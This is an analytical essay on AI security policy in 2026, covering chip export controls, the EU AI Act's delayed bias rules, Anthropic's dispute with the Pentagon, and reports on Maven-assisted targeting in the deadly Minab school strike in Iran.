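In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that the focus on chips rests on a mistake. The title is their name for the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the computing power used to build it, so that restricting computing power prevents misuse.

American policy long used such a measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, ten thousand chips would reach that threshold in about 116 days, while ten would need more than 300 years. A threshold like this therefore applies to almost no one except a few rich companies.

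Gupta and Reddie argue that many useful weapons fall far below it. Ukraine uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and runs them on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Researchers in China have built a dataset for training software to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Software like this depends much more on good data and a clear purpose than on a huge data centre. Chinese companies have also trained strong general models on chips that complied with the export rules.

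Gupta and Reddie's second argument, a political one, is that officials never defined what they meant by turning AI into a weapon, so they had no test for whether a control was working. When the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule, it cited burdens on industry and relations with other countries, not whether weapons would become easier to build. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by an actor's intent or a system's immediate capabilities, and measure it with regularly updated tests of data, algorithms and computing power together.

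They also argue that controls based on computing power keep poorer countries dependent on foreign companies while overlooking the surveillance software those countries already import. The November rule gives them a new example, because American-owned companies in Malaysia or Brazil can receive chips without the new licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but local companies can't. BIS has a practical reason for this, since American owners are easier to investigate, but access still depends partly on the owner's nationality.

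The main reply is that chips are easier to control than any other input to an AI system. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors can count them, whereas people can email data and algorithms across a border. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls can work only where such physical chokepoints exist, and criticised the June order for that reason. Reddie partly agrees, writing in his later article on the order that software is harder to regulate than physical goods, and that access to a model in the cloud may be harder still.

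A poor measure can be worth using if nothing better is enforceable, but only for the threats it tracks. Restricting chips won't stop a small program that guides a drone. It seems more useful against hacking, because the newest frontier models have done best in hacking tests, and companies need large data centres to train them. It may only delay a rival by months, but defenders can use that time to repair their systems. The "mirage" criticism is therefore convincing against the claim that chip controls prevent AI weapons in general, but much less so against the claim that they slow rivals' development of the most capable general models.

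The June order shows that measuring capabilities directly isn't easy either. Lutnick reacted to what a model could do rather than how much computing power had gone into it, which is closer to what Gupta and Reddie recommend. But he had no agreed test, so the order led to a dispute over whether the capability was dangerous at all.

### Other steps in 2026

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select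 those partners.

Most of the order is about defence. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches. It also told agencies to make security tools more available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, yet ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. The two are strictly consistent, because the clause limits only what that section authorises and does not restrict the department's older export powers. But Spencer Fane argues that the threat of another letter makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice. A company that declines to offer early access now knows it could receive such a letter after launch. Multiple sources told Fox Business that officials had described Fable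 5 as the framework's first test case.

The Washington Examiner reported that in October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. The November chip rule also uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

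The United States was also talking to China about AI while trying to hold it back. In September, according to Axios, it announced a dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. BIS released the chip rule for public inspection on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. After they met in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

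## Whether the security agenda pushes aside other concerns

Critics of the security agenda believe that governments neglect societal harms such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs because they are preoccupied with hostile actors. For this to be true, work on those harms must have lost attention, money, staff or legal force, security work must have gained it, and the gain must have caused the loss. The British and American institutes both moved away from work on bias in 2025, but they are two small organisations, and their shift is not enough to establish what whole governments did.

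Causation is the hardest part to establish. As with uplift, it requires a baseline:

displacement = support for work on societal harms without the security agenda − support with it

Nobody can observe what a government would have spent on other concerns without the security agenda, and a shrinking share of the budget is a poor substitute for that figure. Suppose a government spends £10 million of a £100 million AI budget on tackling discrimination, then adds £100 million for cyber defence. The share for discrimination falls from 10% to 5%, but its funding stays the same. If ministers had planned to double the discrimination budget and bought cyber defences instead, security would have displaced that work, but the published figures would be the same.

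Several kinds of change would count as evidence, especially if they happened together:

- An agency's mandate drops a societal harm in the same decision that adds a security task.
- Money or staff move from one to the other.
- Lawmakers postpone rules on societal harms but keep security rules on schedule.
- Public bodies publish less on societal harms as their security output grows.

### Laws, budgets and staff

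The European Union has made the clearest change to a legal timetable. Its AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to check their data for bias and make sure that people can oversee the results. These systems include software that sorts job applicants, assesses credit or helps the police. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

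| AI Act rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

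Lawmakers delayed the EU AI Act's main protection against discrimination by 16 months but kept the duties that cover weapons and cyberattacks on schedule. The delay hurts people whom software treats unfairly, and it fits the pattern we would expect if security were displacing other concerns. But the timetable doesn't show that security was the cause. The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, cited late technical standards and the cost of compliance, not hostile states.

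The nudification ban mainly protects women and children and involves no foreign military threat, so it also doesn't fit a simple contest between security and other concerns. American policy also treats child safety differently from discrimination. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but exempted child safety laws from the federal override it proposed. In Britain, the announcement that excluded bias from the institute's focus also gave it a team on child abuse images.

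All three governments seem more willing to act when there is an offender to catch. Discrimination by software often has no offender, because a company can buy a program that works badly for one group without anyone intending it. Governments that habitually think about AI in terms of attackers could more easily overlook such harms. But ordinary politics could also explain the pattern, since protecting children is popular and costs most AI companies little.

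Budgets provide less evidence that security is displacing other concerns. If American security agencies were taking resources from other work, the cyber agency CISA should have grown, but the administration has cut its staff. Britain is spending £60 million on the first phase of its network of defensive AI agents, more than a hundred times what its scheme against bias provided, but no published record shows that the money for the network came from the scheme.

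Published work on other concerns has mostly narrowed rather than disappeared. The British institute still studies persuasion and emotional dependence, though its reports now largely leave out bias. International summits have put more emphasis on investment and development. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, while later ones in Paris and Delhi were called the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. Security also lost prominence at these later summits, so it can hardly have pushed the other subjects out there.

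### Lower standards in the name of security

Some critics worry more about how safe AI has to be before governments use it than about budgets. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China lets AI companies weaken safety thresholds that engineers established during the Cold War. These thresholds set the level of risk above which somebody has to act.

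Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed some of the first methods of risk analysis. Starr thought technologists should estimate how large a risk is, and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of routine living, and a design target at least a thousand times lower. The United States developed such limits during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why a purported race with China should exempt AI from similar limits.

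Starr also pointed out that one person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for one day each, but a society that cares about individuals regards the first case as worse. Starr believed that autocracies and armed forces give too much weight to the total harm, while democracies consider both the total and the harm to each person. Khlaaf and Myers West think American AI policy is moving towards the autocratic approach because it accepts probable harm to soldiers and civilians for the sake of a national lead.

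Khlaaf and Myers West call the method "safety revisionism". Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" have established meanings in engineering and defence, but AI developers use them more loosely, so a model can appear to have met a standard that nobody has applied to it. They also reject the idea that AI is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than a person. AI fails in different and less predictable ways, so an average error rate can hide failures that a trained person would not make.

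Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about who should decide is persuasive, since no public process has settled how often a targeting system may be wrong. The nuclear comparison is harder to apply, because engineers can estimate how often a valve fails, but a general-purpose model's failure rate changes with the task and the user. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that a system with unknown failure rates doesn't belong in a weapon. They are less fair when they associate people who worry about existential risk with the push for rapid military adoption, since many of those people want AI development to slow down.

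### The race as an argument against rules

Abiri (2025) focuses more on laws in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. A prominent example is the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI told the government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google called for policies that recognised a "global AI competition".

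Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, then asks whether deregulation improves national security. The belief that it does depends on three assumptions. The first is that a technological lead lasts, but he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow companies down, but he thinks clear rules often help them by reducing uncertainty about liability. The third is that moving faster makes a country safer.

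He considers the third assumption the most dangerous. Foreign propagandists have better tools without rules on disclosure and the origin of digital content, and biology is easier to misuse without checks on DNA orders and tests of new models. In the long run, competing countries may deploy systems they can't control. Each country's haste gives the others a reason to hurry, which is why the title echoes "mutually assured destruction".

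The first part of this argument is weaker for hacking than for AI in general, because even a lead of a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems. Abiri also overstates the biological danger when he writes that deregulation puts bioweapon capabilities "in everyone's hands", because novices with 2025 models still failed at most of the laboratory work. Race rhetoric doesn't always succeed either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state laws.

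Both papers mainly criticise the race argument, which differs from concern about hostile use. People worried about losing to China want fewer restrictions on American companies, while those worried about terrorists or foreign hackers may want more, as when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June. The same administration has used both arguments, so the security agenda can lead to either looser or tighter restrictions.

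### The case for putting severe threats first

Defenders of the security agenda argue that officials have limited time and should spend it on severe threats that only a state can handle. A hospital can't deter a foreign intelligence service, and nobody can protect themselves alone from an engineered epidemic. A job applicant whom software has treated unfairly, by contrast, can at least in principle complain to a regulator or go to court.

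The case for the institute focusing on security is more convincing if someone else handles the other harms. In Britain, equality and data protection law applies to AI whatever the institute chooses to test, and regulators already existed to enforce it. But enforcement is difficult because people rarely know that a program rejected them. An institute that tests models before release could help by finding bias that no individual could notice.

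In the United States the defence is weaker. Software seldom has an explicit rule against a group, so most discrimination by software is "disparate impact", in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies, including the regulators responsible for dealing with discrimination, to give such cases low priority.

Defenders also point out that work against criminals protects ordinary people. Fraud and child sexual abuse harm society even though they involve a hostile actor, and their victims outnumber the known victims of AI-assisted terrorism. A government that moves staff from work on bias to work on fraud may still be serving the public rather than the armed forces. But it has put fraud victims ahead of people harmed by biased AI, and its work on fraud doesn't address that harm.

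Perhaps the best argument for the security focus is that security fears have produced oversight that nothing else did. AI companies now let officials test unreleased models, mainly because of hacking and biological risks, while years of concern about discrimination never led to comparable access. Officials could use the same access to study other harms, and the British institute has used it to study persuasion. But access remains mostly voluntary, some of the American tests are secret, and a company that lets officials test its model for hacking risks hasn't agreed to a bias audit.

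### Other explanations

If security were displacing other concerns, security rules should get stronger as other rules weaken. A general push for deregulation would weaken both, and the American record looks more like that. The Trump administration dropped a major chip export rule, allowed some advanced chips to go to China, cut CISA and kept its main programme for testing frontier models voluntary. The June order was a striking but brief exception.

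American policy on bias also has a cause unrelated to AI. The administration opposes diversity programmes throughout government, and its instructions on disparate impact cover landlords and banks as well as software. It would probably have ended the American centre's work on bias even if no hostile state had used AI.

Industrial competition explains better than security why the EU is simplifying its AI rules. The EU worries that it has fallen behind American and Chinese companies, and it has been simplifying rules in other areas too. Security has come closer to displacing other concerns in Britain, where ministers announced the new security focus and the exclusion of bias together. But the wish to please Washington and attract AI companies may also have contributed.

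These explanations overlap with the critics' claim. Abiri shows that companies and politicians often defend deregulation by saying that it protects the country. Security is then part of the argument for weaker rules, even if the original motive was commercial.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A security agenda is most likely to overlook the government's own use of AI. Rules aimed at hostile actors don't restrain government agencies, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

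In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how the armed forces could use Claude. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the dispute followed reports that American forces had used Claude in capturing Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic refused to let the model be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Officials said they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic ruled out, but that a supplier shouldn't tell the military how to operate.

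Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI can combine scattered records, many of which agencies can legally buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If so, restricting agencies to "lawful" uses is a weak limit, because American privacy law developed when no agency had the staff to read everything it could collect.

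Anthropic kept both limits. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage American systems. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

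This is more direct evidence for the critics than any budget figure, because officials used a national security power against a company that wanted to limit surveillance. It doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning the surveillance. Within hours, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said contained similar limits. If that is accurate, the dispute was mostly about who may set and enforce such limits.

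The dispute is awkward for Khlaaf and Myers West as well as for the Pentagon. Starr's principle that a technology company shouldn't decide how much risk society accepts applies whether the company says yes or no. Americans' protection now depends partly on contracts they can't read, but Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

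The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February. Within 24 hours, the attackers had struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven is Palantir's targeting software, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

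The places hit that day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and another UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died.

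American forces were almost certainly responsible. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. The UN mission also attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. In July an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of a school. The administration had still not directly accepted blame.

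The reports also agree that the target information was out of date. The school stood inside or beside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

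AI's contribution is disputed. In March Albergotti reported that people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list that the military built over decades, and Maven's AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. The sources thought AI might have prevented the strike, because satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school.

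Bloomberg gave a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. It reported that Maven used the old label and recommended the site as a target, according to a summary by EconoTimes. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. No specialist in preventing civilian harm assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

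These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People put a wrong label in a database, software passed it on, and other people approved the result without finding the mistake. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) names the AI system in its headline, but its summary also lists outdated intelligence and reduced staffing. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

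Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. The war began the day after Trump told agencies to stop using the model, so the military was evidently still relying on it.

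Whether AI caused the deaths depends on what would have happened without it. Officers with the same list might have attacked the same building, but a slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, and no published report contradicts that. This is only modestly reassuring if the human had very little time to decide.

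Speed can also increase the harm even when accuracy stays the same. The campaign struck 13,000 targets within a month. If 1 in 1,000 were wrongly labelled, 13 strikes would be mistaken, compared with two or three in a slower campaign against 2,600 targets with the same error rate. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, according to Axios, the head of Central Command had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

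Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, worries less about whether a human or a machine decides than about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He said militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians, so companies don't supply them. The Pentagon bought faster targeting and cut the staff who could have questioned the targets. This looks more like security pushing aside other concerns than anything in the AI institutes' budgets does. But both decisions may have come from leaders who valued firepower over restraint, so AI needn't have caused the cuts.

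Congress has had trouble getting answers. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still secret on 26 November. GAO tested civilian chatbots and published its conclusions within eight months, but nine months after Minab there was no official public account of Maven, which had already helped select thousands of targets.

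### Resilience as common ground

Some measures protect people whether a harm comes from an attacker, an accident or a badly designed product. A hospital that can keep working with paper records for a week will cope better with both a ransomware attack and a faulty software update. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the "most neglected" of the defences against AI risk.

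The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they think restricting access can buy time but can't be the main defence. They also think the pace at which people and organisations change limits AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. In their view, reforming institutions gets too little attention, both from people who expect superintelligence to transform everything and from people who want to preserve existing institutions. In the same article, they announced a new organisation to study these questions, so they have an interest in calling the subject neglected.

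*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay from the same school of thought, gives an example of harm with no attacker. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Better testing in hospitals would have caught this, and the staff and procedures used for that testing would also help a hospital notice tampering.

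Resilience is hard to build because it requires thousands of hospitals, schools and local authorities to spend money on events that may never happen, whereas a minister can restrict a model by letter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it, and argues that extraordinary restrictions on new technology have serious downsides. Governments haven't neglected resilience entirely, since the White House's June 2026 order and Britain's defensive AI agents are both meant to strengthen defences.

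Resilience also doesn't remove every conflict between priorities. Backup systems don't help someone when software wrongly refuses them a loan, and they wouldn't have saved the children in Minab. Those cases need enforceable rights and people with the authority to stop a decision.

### Which harms worry the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether security fears distract people from other harms. Their study had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others saw headlines about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

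The result is evidence against one concern displacing others in the public's mind. It is weaker evidence about governments, because funding two priorities is harder than worrying about both. The headlines were also about existential risk, and reports of foreign spies or terrorists might have a different effect.

Surveys suggest that many people worry about everyday harms from AI. In an American survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 66% of adults were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 56% about job losses and 55% about biased decisions. AI experts were just as concerned about bias, but only 25% were highly concerned about job losses. In a 2025 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

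Such results depend heavily on which harms the pollsters list. Most surveys don't ask about biological weapons and biased hiring in the same question, so they can't show how people would choose between them. Public worry is also a poor measure of danger, since most people can't judge how much a chatbot would help someone make a virus.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of American adults in August 2025 did include both kinds of harm. Of those polled, 77% worried that AI could be used to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. In the same poll, taken six months before the strike on Minab, 48% said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, while 24% said it should be allowed to.
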